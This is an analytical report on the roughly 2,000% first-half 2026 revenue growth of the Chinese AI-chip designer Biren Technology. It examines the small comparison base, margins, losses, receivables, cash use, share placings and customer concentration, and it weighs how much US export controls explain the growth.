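# Biren Technology's 2,000% revenue growth in the first half of 2026

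## Biren Technology and the growth figure

Shanghai Biren Technology is a Chinese company that designs AI accelerators, chips that speed up training and running AI models. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was RMB1,235.5 million (about $184 million), up 1,997.6% from RMB58.9 million in the same period of 2025. Journalists rounded the increase to 2,000%. In September, a computer hardware news site reported the figure in a headline and attributed the growth to US export controls. According to the site, the controls had pushed Nvidia and AMD, the American designers of AI accelerators, out of the Chinese market, and Chinese companies were benefiting from their absence.

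A reader could conclude from that headline that the growth is as large as it sounds and that the departure of Nvidia and AMD caused it. Company accounts can settle most of the first claim. The second is harder to establish because it requires knowing who bought the chips, what the chips can do, when governments changed the rules and how many chips the factories could supply.

### From profit alert to headline

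Biren Technology first disclosed its growth on 16 August 2026, under Hong Kong listing rules that require companies to disclose information that could move their share price. In its *Profit Alert* (2026), the board told investors to expect first-half revenue of RMB1,150 million to RMB1,300 million, an increase of 1,852% to 2,107%. The board gave three reasons. Demand was strong because customers were adopting AI coding tools, generative AI and AI agents that work through long tasks. Biren's business had matured, with better software, more deliveries and a wider range of customers. Revenue in the first half of 2025 had also been low, with deliveries of high-end products concentrated in the second half of that year, which "amplified" the growth rate. The board did not mention export controls. Biren's shares rose 6.97% after the alert, according to Lee's *Biren profit alert*, an article on the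 business news site Bamboo Works.

Biren Technology published the exact figure on 28 August in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Management attributed the increase to strong demand and new customers, which had led to large shipments of its Bili accelerators and of whole computing clusters. Again the company did not name export controls as a cause. Its closest reference was to a "tightening global supply landscape", which could just as easily mean shortages of memory and factory capacity. That afternoon the technology desk of the Chinese portal iFeng (凤凰网科技) published a short item, *壁仞科技发布2026年上半年财报* (2026), which gave the revenue, profit and loss figures without explaining them.

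Biren's silence about export controls is weak evidence that they did not contribute to its growth. "Strong demand" can include buyers who preferred Nvidia's chips but could not get them, and a company has little reason to tell its shareholders that it owes its sales to a foreign government.

On 9 September the market research firm Jon Peddie Research, which follows the graphics-chip industry, published *Biren revenue surges nearly 2,000%* (Blackwood, 2026). Blackwood argued that domestic substitution, the replacement of foreign chips in China with Chinese ones, was turning from a government aim into actual orders because of tightening US restrictions, the construction of computing centres in China and the relocation of supply chains there. The firm's earlier *Biren bets on China's AI silicon independence* also argued that export controls speed up demand for Chinese chips.

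Blackwood wrote that the growth figure looks dramatic mainly because Biren started from close to zero. The same article puts Nvidia's share of China's GPGPU market (GPGPUs are the kind of AI accelerator that both Nvidia and Biren sell) at 97.6%, but gives no year. If that share is current, it contradicts the idea that Nvidia has left the market, but an old figure would be of little use for judging 2026.

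A day later, on 10 September, Tom's Hardware published *China's AI accelerator supplier Biren posts 2,000% year-over-year revenue growth*, which drew on Jon Peddie Research. The headline added that "US export controls benefit homegrown chips as Nvidia and AMD exit market", mentioning only the export controls from Blackwood's three forces. The story's argument rests on timing, because Biren's sales began to climb in the second half of 2025, after American companies led by Nvidia had stopped supplying China. That sequence is suggestive, but it also fits other explanations. Biren Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) dates volume production of the BR106 and BR166 chips to the same year, and a chip designer's sales tend to jump when its products become available in quantity.

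*Nvidia's China-based rival posts 4,300% revenue jump* (Paoli, 2025) paired similar facts on 28 August 2025, exactly a year before Biren's results. It reported the growth of Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI accelerators, alongside Nvidia's statement that it had sold none of its H20 chips to China.

### The company

Zhang Wen, who trained as a lawyer, founded Biren in September 2019. Zhang had been president of SenseTime, a Chinese AI company known for face recognition, since January 2018. Biren unveiled its first chip, the BR100, in 2022 and claimed it could match Nvidia's H100, according to *Biren's HK IPO to Tap Redhot Market for AI Chip Stocks*. In October 2023 the US government placed Biren on the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive goods under US export rules. Biren continued with other products, the BR106, BR110 and BR166, and listed in Hong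 Kong on 2 January 2026. The shares sold at HK$19.60 and closed the first day at HK$34.46, up almost 76%. *AI chip designer Biren's shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong* (Cha and Li, 2026) grouped Biren with the "Four Little Dragons", Chinese GPU companies that looked like contenders for the market share Nvidia was leaving behind. Investors therefore knew the export-control explanation eight months before the headline.

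### Chips, memory and software

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, began as a chip for drawing images on a screen. Drawing requires the same simple calculation for millions of pixels, so a GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time, while an ordinary processor has a few powerful ones. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, largely multiply big tables of numbers, and this work can be divided in much the same way. A GPGPU is a GPU that programmers can use for general computing. Some companies instead build AI accelerators, which are designed only for neural networks and did not develop from graphics chips. Figures for the GPGPU market exclude these accelerators, so market shares that seem contradictory sometimes differ only in whether they count them.

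Customers use AI accelerators for training and inference. Training builds a model by processing enormous amounts of text or images and adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model's predictions improve. It can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and because the chips must keep exchanging results, slow links or frequent breakdowns waste the whole cluster's time. Inference uses the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. A single chip or a modest group of them can often handle a request, so inference is usually easier to move to a new supplier. Biren Technology, which sells accelerators for both uses, told shareholders that the industry's work was shifting from training towards inference, partly because one request to an AI agent can set off several rounds of inference.

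Like most chip designers, Biren depends on a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry prints the designer's finished layout onto discs of silicon, which takes months and requires some of the world's most expensive machinery. Very few foundries can make advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan is the leader. Designers cannot easily switch foundries because each foundry's process has its own rules, and a move can mean redoing much of the layout.

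The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor. An AI accelerator can process data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, and HBM reduces the time the accelerator sits idle by delivering data faster. A designer can sell only as many accelerators as its foundry and memory suppliers allow, so a jump in revenue may mean that more customers want the product, or that the company has finally obtained enough parts to meet existing demand.

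Buyers also have to consider software. Nvidia's CUDA is a set of programming tools and ready-made routines that lets programmers run calculations on Nvidia's chips without managing every detail of the hardware. Engineers have spent years writing and tuning programs for CUDA. To move those programs to another company's chip, someone must translate them, test them and recover the lost speed. Biren has an equivalent, BIRENSUPA, and has adapted it to work with PyTorch, the framework in which many AI developers write their models, so that customers have less to rewrite. Lee counts the habit of building on CUDA among the biggest hurdles for Chinese GPUs.

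Export controls could plausibly help a company like Biren. As long as Chinese customers can buy Nvidia's chips, the difficulty of leaving CUDA gives them a reason to stay. When the chips are scarce or forbidden, they have to switch anyway or go without. Tom's Hardware's *China's Cambricon posts first profit* makes a similar argument about Cambricon, that Nvidia's better software hardly matters to customers who cannot get enough of its GPUs. The mechanism makes sense, but it does not establish how much of Biren's revenue came about this way.

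### Export licences and the Entity List

Under US chip export controls, a company that wants to send a controlled item to China must apply for a licence from the Commerce Department, which can refuse. Some of the rules limit which AI accelerators Nvidia and AMD may sell to Chinese buyers, while the Entity List limits what the companies on it may receive.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Entity List, and adds organisations that it has reason to believe are acting, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. *Entity List Additions* (2023) added seven companies with Biren in their names, effective 17 October 2023. It set a "presumption of denial" for licence applications, so applicants should expect a refusal unless they can justify an exception. The licence requirement also covers certain goods made abroad with American technology,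 which matters a great deal to a chip designer because foundries everywhere rely on American tools and software.

US policy therefore both helps and hurts Biren. Limits on Nvidia's sales remove a competitor, but the Entity List makes it harder for Biren to obtain the manufacturing it needs to take Nvidia's place.

### Growth from a small base

Year-on-year growth compares a period with the same period a year before. One subtracts the old figure from the new, then divides by the old. For Biren, in millions of renminbi:

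(1,235.5 − 58.9) ÷ 58.9 = 19.976, or 1,997.6%

Revenue was thus about 21 times what it had been, an increase of nearly 20 times the earlier figure. The Securities Times (证券时报), a Chinese financial daily, gave the increase in its headline, *壁仞科技上半年营收增长近20倍 亏损收窄* ("Biren Technology's first-half revenue up nearly 20 times, loss narrows").

The old figure is the denominator in that division, so a small one makes the result very large. For example, a hypothetical new bakery that sells 100 loaves in its first spring and 2,100 in its second has grown by 2,000%. An established bakery that goes from 100,000 loaves to 150,000 has grown by only 50%, but it added 50,000 loaves compared with the new bakery's 2,000. If the new bakery adds another 2,000 loaves the following spring, its growth rate will drop to 95%, even though the increase in loaves is the same as the year before.

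Cambricon's growth rate fell sharply as its business became much larger. A year after its 4,300% growth, Zheng (2026) reported in *Cambricon Slides Even as Chinese AI Chipmaker's First-Half Earnings Double* that its revenue had "more than doubled". Biren itself has grown faster than the 2,000% reported for the first half of 2026. Its revenue rose by more than 12,000% between 2022 and 2023, from RMB0.5 million to RMB62.0 million, which was still tiny for a chip company.

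The small base also makes the percentage sensitive to delivery timing. If customers had taken delivery of another RMB50 million of equipment before the end of June 2025, growth in the first half of 2026 would have been about 1,035% on the same 2026 sales. Orders for computing clusters are large and irregular, so a shift of that size between half-years would not be unusual.

The growth figure also depends on the period used for comparison. The 2,000% figure compares the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025, when revenue was low. Lee calculated that Biren took in about RMB976 million in the second half of 2025. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 27% higher than that.

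## What Biren's accounts show

The headlines left out that Biren made slightly less gross profit in the first half of 2026 than in the second half of 2025, and that most of the improvement in its loss came from an accounting change when it listed.

### The standing of the figures

The first-half figures are unaudited, as is normal for half-year results in Hong Kong. Biren Technology's *Interim Results Announcement* (2026) says that its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, reviewed them under the international standard for interim accounts. A review is less thorough than an audit: the accountants question management and look for inconsistent figures, but they do not normally count inventory or ask customers to confirm what they owe.

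PricewaterhouseCoopers audited the 2025 accounts. Biren does not publish separate results for the second half of a year, so every figure below for the second half of 2025 is the audited annual total minus the first-half figure.

### Growth over other periods

Simply Wall St's *Shanghai Biren Technology (SEHK:6082) Heavy 1H 2025 Loss Tests High‑Growth Bullish Narratives* (2026), an article on a site for investors, gives Biren's revenue for each half of 2024. Together with the company's own figures, this provides revenue for five consecutive half-years.

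| Half-year | Revenue (RMB million) | Change from the same half a year earlier | Change from the previous half |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half 2024 | 39.3 | | |
| Second half 2024 | 297.5 | | +657% |
| First half 2025 | 58.9 | +50% | −80% |
| Second half 2025 | 975.7 | +228% | +1,556% |
| First half 2026 | 1,235.5 | +1,998% | +27% |

Biren earned most of its revenue in the second half of both 2024 and 2025, 88% and 94% of the year's total respectively. Shortly before the listing, The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, correctly reported that revenue in the first half of 2025 had grown 50% from a year earlier. But it had also dropped by four-fifths from the previous half. The 2,000% growth is measured against that low base, which explains the board's remark about amplification.

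If Biren had earned its 2025 revenue evenly through the year, at RMB517.3 million per half, its revenue in the first half of 2026 would have grown 139% rather than roughly 2,000%.

Comparing twelve-month periods avoids the problem without assumptions, because each period contains one first half and one second half. Biren's revenue in the twelve months to June 2026 was RMB2,211.3 million. For the twelve months to June 2025, Stock Analysis' *Shanghai Biren Technology Income Statement*, a page of company data, gives RMB356.4 million. Revenue therefore grew by 520%, to about six times its previous level. This is probably the fairest single measure of Biren's growth over a year.

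Biren Technology's annual growth rate has fallen as the company has grown. It reported revenue of RMB336.8 million in 2024, up 443%, and RMB1,034.6 million in 2025, up 207%, after a much larger percentage increase in 2023. The amount of revenue added each year still rose, from RMB61.5 million in 2023 to RMB274.8 million in 2024 and RMB697.8 million in 2025.

Half-yearly revenue rose by RMB1,176.6 million between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and RMB916.8 million of that increase, or 78%, had come by the second half of 2025. An explanation of the 2,000% growth therefore has to focus mainly on what happened to Biren around the middle of 2025. Events in 2026 can account for only the remaining RMB259.8 million, unless sales would otherwise have fallen back as they did at the start of 2025.

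If Biren sells as much in the second half of 2026 as it did in the first, its year-on-year revenue growth will fall from 2,000% to 27%.

### What Biren sold

Biren earned RMB1,168.1 million, or 94.5% of its revenue, from what it calls intelligent computing solutions, up from RMB58.2 million a year earlier. The category includes both Bili accelerators and complete computing clusters, but Biren does not report the two separately or say how many chips it shipped. A company that supplies a whole cluster may also charge for servers and networking equipment, so its revenue can grow faster than its chip shipments. The accounts alone do not show whether this happened at Biren.

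Software brought in RMB65.2 million. Biren reported no software revenue in the first half of 2025, and its breakdown for that full year has no line for software. Software made up only 5% of total revenue but a quarter of the increase since the second half of 2025. Without it, revenue would have grown about 20% from that half. Biren does not identify the buyers or say whether they bought the software alone or as part of a cluster, so it is hard to judge whether the income will recur.

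Biren still earns very little from services. It made RMB2.0 million from research for customers, RMB0.1 million from support and extended warranties, and RMB0.2 million in agent fees. It earned nothing from renting out computing clusters, which had brought in RMB0.7 million a year earlier.

### Gross margin

Biren Technology's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of goods sold, rose from 31.9% in the first half of 2025 to 42.7% in the first half of 2026. The company attributed the rise to sales of products for training AI models in data centres. The 2026 margin compares less favourably with that of the second half of 2025.

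| RMB million | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | First half 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 58.9 | 975.7 | 1,235.5 |
| Cost of sales | 40.1 | 437.5 | 708.4 |
| Gross profit | 18.8 | 538.2 | 527.1 |
| Gross margin | 31.9% | 55.2% | 42.7% |
| Research and development | 571.6 | 904.5 | 804.4 |
| Operating loss | 592.3 | 449.5 | 396.3 |
| Adjusted loss | 551.6 | 322.2 | 337.2 |

From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, Biren's revenue rose by 27%, or RMB259.8 million, but its cost of sales rose by 62%, so gross profit fell by RMB11.1 million. Gross margin was 53.2% in 2024 and 53.8% in 2025, so the low margin in the first half of 2025 looks like the exception. Sales in that half were only RMB58.9 million, so a single low-margin contract could have pulled the average down.

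Biren has not explained the fall since late 2025. On costs, it has said only that the cost of sales grew with the business, mainly because of spending on semiconductors and tooling. The fall has at least three plausible causes.

Parts may have become more expensive. Biren referred in August to tightening supply, and in October it told investors that the prices of key materials, components and manufacturing capacity had risen sharply. But the October statement covers the period since early July, so it is better evidence of higher costs in the second half of 2026 than in the first.

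Biren's product mix may have changed. Equipment that Biren buys in and resells as part of a cluster probably earns a lower margin than its own chips. Biren was already delivering large clusters in the second half of 2025, when the margin was 55%, so this explanation works only if bought-in equipment has since become a larger share of sales.

Biren may also have lowered its prices. It has begun volume deliveries to major internet companies, which can usually negotiate discounts. Lee, who wrote before the full results came out, took Biren's steady 2025 margin as a sign that it had not relied too heavily on price cuts to win orders. The new margin removes much of the support for that view but does not prove that prices fell.

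Software makes the decline slightly harder to explain, because an extra copy of a program costs little to supply. If the RMB65.2 million of software had no direct cost, the rest of Biren's business had a gross margin of 39.5%.

Biren's margin fell. If export controls on Nvidia's chips had left Chinese customers with few alternatives, Biren could have charged more, and its margin would probably have risen. Export controls may still have helped, because rising costs could have hidden an increase in prices and Biren also competes with other Chinese designers. But the lower margin suggests that any help came more through the volume of sales than through profit on each sale.

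### The loss

Biren's loss for the period fell by 76%, from RMB1,600.5 million to RMB377.2 million. The end of its redemption liabilities accounted for RMB1,010.9 million, or 83%, of the reduction.

These liabilities arose because investors who had bought shares before Biren's listing could, in certain circumstances, make the company buy them back. Under accounting rules, Biren had to treat this right as a debt, which grew as the company became more valuable. Biren recorded the increase as a cost, even though it paid out no cash. This item accounted for RMB15,470.5 million of its RMB16,493.0 million loss for the whole of 2025.

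The investors' rights ended with the listing, and the company reclassified the liability of RMB28,524.9 million as shareholders' equity. The related cost cannot recur in later periods, so Biren's loss for the whole of 2026 will almost certainly be far below that of 2025, however well or badly the business has done.

The operating loss, which excludes redemption liabilities, is a better guide. It fell by 33%, from RMB592.3 million to RMB396.3 million. Gross profit rose by RMB508.4 million, but higher research spending offset RMB232.8 million of the gain, and a swing from other gains to other losses offset another RMB84.2 million. Selling and administrative costs hardly changed, totalling RMB155.7 million. That is an achievement for a company whose sales grew so much, though a few large orders need fewer salespeople than many small ones.

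Biren prefers its adjusted loss, which excludes redemption liabilities, listing expenses and share-based pay. That measure fell 39% year on year, to RMB337.2 million, but rose about 5% from the second half of 2025. The operating loss fell by RMB53.2 million between those two halves, but a RMB70.8 million drop in share-based pay and listing expenses more than accounts for that improvement.

#### The exchange loss

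An unusual net foreign exchange loss of RMB164.9 million made Biren's results for the first half of 2026 look worse. Biren attributed the loss only to movements in exchange rates. The most likely source is the money from its listing, which it received in Hong Kong dollars. Biren keeps its accounts in renminbi, so any foreign currency it held lost value in the accounts when the renminbi strengthened. A fall of about 3% in the renminbi value of the listing proceeds would have caused a loss of that size. Biren also gained RMB63.1 million on a forward contract, an agreement to exchange currency at a fixed rate, which offset part of the loss.

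The exchange loss is unrelated to chip sales. Biren reports it under "other gains and losses", and without that line in either half, its adjusted loss would have fallen from about RMB309 million in the second half of 2025 to RMB256 million in the first half of 2026. The business therefore probably improved by roughly 17% over those six months, much less than the year-on-year comparison implies.

#### Research spending

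Research and development cost RMB804.4 million, up 41% from a year earlier, as Biren worked on new products and hired more engineers. Research spending went from almost ten times revenue in the first half of 2025 to 65% of revenue a year later, because sales grew much faster. It was 11% lower than in the second half of 2025, which helped to limit the loss.

Gross profit covered only about two-thirds of research spending. At the current gross margin of 42.7%, Biren would need about RMB2,250 million in half-year revenue to cover its research, selling and administrative costs, 82% more than it had in the first half. At the 55.2% margin of late 2025, it would need about RMB1,740 million, or 41% more. These estimates exclude other income, such as bank interest, which contributed RMB127.3 million in the first half. They also assume costs stay the same, and Lee expects research to remain expensive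 because GPU generations follow each other so quickly.

### Unpaid invoices

A company records revenue when it hands over the goods, even if the customer pays months later. Biren's customers owed it RMB1,116.9 million at the end of June 2026, up from RMB532.3 million at the end of 2025. By 28 August, when Biren published its results, it had collected RMB260.3 million, or 23.3%, of the June balance.

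Unpaid invoices more than doubled in six months, while revenue was only 27% higher than in the previous half. Management described the increase in unpaid invoices as in line with revenue growth, which is true when revenue is compared with a year earlier.

The age of the invoices may explain this. Biren had recorded the revenue behind RMB982.4 million of them between April and June. Chinese invoices include value-added tax, which is 13% on most goods, but revenue excludes it. Without the tax, these invoices represent about RMB869 million of revenue, or 70% of the half-year total. The true share for April to June must be at least about that high, because some customers had presumably paid for their deliveries before the end of June.

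Revenue was therefore at least RMB869 million in the second quarter and at most RMB366 million in the first. Demand could have been accelerating, or a few large clusters could have happened to be ready before the half-year closed. Biren does not publish quarterly figures, and the ages of its invoices are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The bunching makes the half-year comparisons sensitive to delivery dates. If 25% of the second-quarter deliveries had slipped into July, revenue for the half would have been about RMB1,018 million, only 4% above the second half of 2025. Year-on-year growth would still have been about 1,630%, so the headlines would have looked much the same.

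The low rate of collection is not alarming on its own, because Biren normally gives customers between 30 and 180 days to pay, so some invoices from late June would not fall due until December. A more informative figure is the RMB97.4 million that customers still owed at the end of June for goods delivered between six months and a year earlier. All of that money must relate to sales in the last quarter of 2025, because Biren had no unpaid invoices between three and six months old at the end of 2025.

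At the end of December 2025, customers owed Biren RMB521.2 million for that quarter's sales. By the end of June, they had paid 81% of it, and the other 19% was past Biren's longest normal credit period. Biren expects no serious problems and has set aside RMB15.7 million, or 1.4% of what customers owe, for invoices that they may never pay. If the same share of the much larger invoices from spring 2026 went unpaid for as long, nearly RMB190 million would be overdue at the end of the year.

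### Cash

The results announcement omits the cash flow statement. International accounting rules require one in the full interim report, which Biren published on 17 September, according to the filings list on etnet, a Hong Kong financial site. The balance sheet is enough for a rough estimate of cash flow.

Biren began the year with RMB2,822.7 million in cash, deposits and similar holdings. It then received RMB5,631.4 million from its listing, after costs, and increased its bank loans by RMB100.0 million. At the end of June it held RMB6,147.2 million. In millions of renminbi:

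2,822.7 + 5,631.4 + 100.0 − 6,147.2 = 2,406.9

About RMB2.4 billion in cash had gone in six months. Part of the difference may be the exchange loss, which lowers the value of a deposit without any spending, so RMB2.2 billion to RMB2.4 billion is a safer estimate of the cash Biren used. The estimate includes equipment and investments as well as daily operations. Even so, Biren used nearly twice as much cash as it recorded in revenue.

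The cash Biren used was several times its reported loss, because most of it went into things that do not count as costs yet. Unpaid invoices grew by RMB584.6 million, advance payments to suppliers by RMB1,069.2 million, and stocks of goods by RMB266.2 million. These increases total RMB1,920.0 million.

Some of this money should come back when customers pay and when Biren turns the parts into products it can sell. Until then, Biren has to fund both its customers' unpaid bills and its purchases of parts. By the end of June, customers had paid Biren only RMB68.7 million in advance, while Biren had paid suppliers RMB1,534.0 million for goods and services it had not yet received. Under those terms, faster growth requires more cash, which Biren has raised by selling shares.

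### Money from shareholders

Reuters' *China AI chip firm Biren raises US$717mil in Hong Kong IPO* (2026) reported the January listing on the day it took place. The US$717 million corresponds to the 284.8 million shares in the original offer, at HK$19.60 each. In February, Biren issued another 42.7 million shares at the same price under an option to enlarge the offer, which brought the total raised to HK$6,420.4 million. After costs, it kept HK$6,203.6 million and had spent 31% of that by the end of June.

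Biren raised more money through a placing, a sale of new shares to a small group of selected investors. It sold 153 million shares at HK$46.20 each, more than double the listing price, and received HK$7,037.6 million after costs. The placing closed on 8 July, so the first-half accounts don't include the money. It raised more than the cash Biren used in those six months, and it closed before Biren announced its revenue growth.

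Three months later, Biren announced the sale of 130 million more shares at HK$31.08 each in *根据一般授权配售新H股* ("Placing of new H shares under general mandate", 2026), a notice dated 8 October. The price was almost 10% below the previous day's close and 33% below the price in July. Biren expected to receive HK$4,019.7 million after costs. etnet lists the completion notice on 12 October.

Biren was not about to run out of money. By 30 September it had used only HK$982.8 million, or 14%, of the July proceeds. It explained that its committed or planned spending on its next generation of chips exceeded the amounts it had set aside for them.

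Biren is still funding its expansion much more with money from investors than from customers. The listing and the two placings raised HK$17,260.9 million after costs in just over nine months, about twelve times the company's revenue in the first half of 2026.

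## Who buys Biren's chips

Biren's growth in 2025 came mainly from five customers it has not named. They supplied 71.3% of that year's revenue and apparently had bought nothing from the company in 2024. Any explanation of the 2,000% figure therefore has to include why they started buying.

### Few customers, and mostly new ones

Biren began earning money from its accelerators in 2023, when most of its 12 customers were small companies trying them out. In 2024 it had 14 customers, mainly leading companies in their industries.

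| Period | Customers | Largest customer's share of revenue | Five largest customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12 | 85.7% | 98.1% |
| 2024 | 14 | 54.5% | 90.3% |
| First half 2025 | 12 | 33.3% | 97.9% |
| Full year 2025 | at least 12 | 19.1% | 71.3% |

Biren depended much less on any single buyer in 2025 than it had before, but losing one large customer could still have cost it a tenth to a fifth of its revenue.

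Biren Technology identifies its largest customers only by letter in the notes to its 2025 accounts. Customers A to E each spent between RMB110.8 million and RMB197.6 million that year. All five have a dash in the 2024 column, which normally means no sales. Customers F, G and H accounted for 77% of revenue in 2024. G and H have a dash for 2025, while F still bought from Biren, but its purchases fell below 10% of revenue.

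These figures imply that the newcomers contributed about two-thirds or more of the jump in revenue in the middle of 2025. Biren's five largest customers spent a total of RMB57.7 million in the first half, so A to E cannot have spent more than that. They must therefore have spent at least RMB680.4 million in the second half, or 70% of Biren's revenue for the period, an increase of at least RMB622.7 million.

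The new customers arrived at about the same time as the BR166 chip. *Biren Technology Begins IPO Today* (2025), an article on the Chinese-technology news site Pandaily, reported that Biren expected mass production of the chip to begin in the second half of 2025.

Biren's sales history is too short to show whether customers come back. Two of its three largest buyers in 2024 seem to have bought nothing in 2025, but a company that has just built a computing cluster may not need another for several years.

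Biren Technology's results for the first half of 2026 did not give the share of revenue that came from its largest customers. The company said only that its customer base had broadened further. Its 2026 annual report, due by the end of April 2027, should include those figures.

### How cluster deliveries make revenue uneven

Biren earned most of its 2024 revenue from individual cards, which are circuit boards that carry an accelerator and plug into a server. In 2025 it also delivered several clusters of more than a thousand cards each. Biren generally records revenue from a sale once it has adapted the system for the customer and the customer has accepted it. If a cluster is nearly finished on 30 June and accepted a week later, all of its revenue may therefore fall in the second half of the year.

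Customers A to E each spent more in 2025 than all of Biren's customers combined spent in the first half of that year. If customer E, the smallest of the five, had accepted all of its RMB110.8 million of purchases by the end of June 2025, revenue for that half would have been up to RMB169.7 million. Growth in the first half of 2026 could then have been as low as about 630% instead of 2,000%, even though every customer's purchases for 2025 would have been the same.

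### The orders of December 2025

On 15 December 2025, less than three weeks before its listing, Biren had 24 unfilled binding orders worth RMB821.8 million. It had also signed five framework agreements and 24 sales contracts worth RMB1,240.7 million in total. Tom's Hardware's *Biren kicks off Hong Kong IPO* (2025) combined the two amounts into about 2.1 billion yuan of "pending and contracted orders". Pandaily reported outstanding orders of about $159 million, which matches neither amount. At the exchange rate of the time, the binding orders were worth about $117 million and the agreements and contracts about $176 million.

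The combined total includes commitments that were not equally firm. A binding order requires the customer to take and pay for specified goods. A framework agreement usually sets terms for later orders, such as prices and delivery arrangements, but often lets the customer decide how much to buy. A sales contract is normally binding, but Biren grouped its sales contracts with its framework agreements and said that they would contribute to revenue when realised. It did not say how much of the RMB1,240.7 million belonged to each type, or what would happen if a customer withdrew.

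Biren warned investors that customers might cancel or postpone even binding orders. At the end of 2025, it held RMB77.4 million in advance payments for goods and services it had yet to deliver, less than 4% of the combined value of the December commitments. Customers may also have to pay a penalty if they cancel.

The binding orders equalled 67% of Biren's revenue in the first half of 2026, and all the commitments together equalled 167%. Biren may have filled some of the orders before the end of December, and the order values may include value-added tax, which revenue excludes. But even if Biren filled every binding order in the first half of 2026, at least RMB413.7 million of its revenue came from the other commitments or from new business. Some of it could well be new business, because Biren usually signs a contract one to three months after first talking to a customer.

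Before 2026 began, customers had already committed to buying a large part of what Biren could sell early that year. Changes to export rules in 2026 cannot have caused those commitments, although earlier restrictions, or the expectation of new ones, could have.

### Known deployments and their owners

Pandaily reported that Biren had deployed clusters with all three major Chinese telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, which the Chinese state controls. They are Biren's clearest state-owned customers, but neither Biren nor Pandaily has said how much they spent.

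The best-documented cluster uses LightSphere X, a SuperPod system that links its accelerators with light instead of electrical signals. Biren Technology reported that a "national-level intelligent computing center" had installed 2,048 cards with this system. By August 2026 the company was describing commercial deployments of several thousand cards. It named neither the computing centre nor the "ecosystem partners" it credited as co-designers of the system. The label "national-level" suggests that the centre is part of a government programme and probably receives some public money, but a company could still own and run it.

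In the first half of 2026, Biren Technology and unnamed partners also built a cluster in the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei region. It provides computing power to manufacturing, aerospace and electronics companies. Biren has not said who owns or paid for the cluster. Private companies may rent time on a cluster that a local government financed, so its users do not reliably show who bought the chips.

In 2025 Biren set up a "Domestic AI Joint Laboratory" with StepFun, a Chinese developer of large AI models, and Shanghai Yidian AI Computing Services, which belongs to a group owned by the Shanghai government. The three companies aim to lower the cost of running AI models by designing chips and models to work together. Biren has not identified either partner as a large customer.

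Biren's long list of compatible models includes models from Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, but that doesn't show that these companies buy its chips. Biren's engineers can make a published model run on their chips without its developer buying anything.

### The move into internet companies

Biren Technology announced in August 2026 that it had passed the supplier checks of major internet customers and "commenced volume delivery". Sales to China's big internet companies would be some of the best evidence of commercial demand, because these companies run AI services for huge numbers of users, have engineers who can compare chips in detail, and lose money if a cluster performs badly.

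Internet companies' prominence among Biren's customers looks recent. Biren put them at the top of its customer list in August. In its annual report five months earlier, it had listed national computing centres, telecom operators, commercial data centres, AI developers and other enterprises among the customers for its large clusters, but had not mentioned internet companies.

Biren did not name these customers or say how many cards it had delivered or how much they had paid. "Volume delivery" could mean tens of thousands of cards or a first batch of a few hundred. Biren also presented these customers as a source of future growth, which suggests they had not yet contributed much. A large internet company normally tests a new supplier on a small part of its work before relying on it, so later orders will be more informative than the first ones.

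If deliveries began only in 2026, they also came too late to explain the jump in the second half of 2025.

### Demand or mandate

Blackwood concluded that, among Biren's customers, "procurement demand, not policy mandate, now drives adoption." If that is right, customers are buying Biren's chips because they need computing power, and would continue to do so without government pressure. This goes further than the argument that Chinese substitution has begun to produce real orders.

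When a buyer is state-owned, it is difficult to tell how much of its demand comes from government policy. A telecom operator that orders a cluster presumably has work for it, but may also be carrying out a policy of buying Chinese chips. Blackwood lists telecom operators, national computing platforms and commercial computing centres as the customers for Biren's thousand-card projects. Policy could easily influence the first two groups, and may influence the third if local governments help to pay for the centres. The Chinese government also promotes two of the factors that Blackwood credits, new computing centres and local supply chains.

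Biren's financial results do not settle whether subsidies supported its sales. Blackwood took the company's higher gross margin and smaller losses as signs that it was not "just growing on subsidized volume". But Biren would record a subsidized customer's purchase as ordinary revenue, and a customer spending public money may accept a higher price, which would raise the margin. The margin had also fallen since the second half of 2025.

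Biren reported that its other income nearly tripled to RMB289.6 million in 2025, mainly because government grants increased. The grants are not part of revenue, so they did not inflate the revenue growth figure, but they help pay for the research needed to develop its products.

Blackwood's view still has some merit. A general instruction to buy Chinese chips can create demand, but customers still choose the supplier, so Biren has to compete with other Chinese designers on performance, price and delivery. The growing number of large buyers is consistent with this view, as is the arrival of internet companies, if their orders turn out to be substantial.

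For 2025, though, Blackwood's claim goes beyond the evidence. The customers that Biren and others have described include several with close ties to the state, but outsiders can't tell whether these account for a tenth of Biren's revenue or most of it. Chinese rules also discourage purchases of foreign chips, so even a private company's choice of Biren may not be entirely free.

### What the missing names hide

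If outsiders knew the names of customers A to E, they could check whether those customers had used Nvidia's chips and tried to buy more before turning to Biren. A customer that replaced a cancelled Nvidia order with Biren's chips would be strong evidence that American export controls contributed to Biren's growth, while a new computing centre that had always planned to use Chinese chips would be much weaker evidence of this.

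Biren's five largest customers up to mid-2025 were Chinese companies in information and communications technology, data centres and AI solutions. Such companies often buy equipment to build systems for others, so customer names alone might not be enough to identify who ultimately pays for the chips. A private contractor could appear in Biren's accounts as the customer while a city government paid for the cluster, or a state-owned contractor could be working for a private AI developer. The accounts also cannot show how heavily the accelerators are used after delivery, which would help to distinguish real need from purchases made to satisfy a policy.

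Biren Technology's directors stated that, to the best of their knowledge, neither they nor any shareholder with more than 5% of the company had an interest in its five largest customers or suppliers in 2025. The statement does not cover smaller shareholders, such as an investment company that holds 3.31% of Biren and is majority-owned by China Cinda, a state-controlled asset manager.

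## What specifications and tests show about the chips

Biren has not published the computing speed or memory size of the chips it sells. The large figures in press coverage are for the 2022 BR100, which is not among its current products. It is therefore hard to tell whether Biren gained customers in late 2025 because its chips had become good enough or because Nvidia's had become hard to buy.

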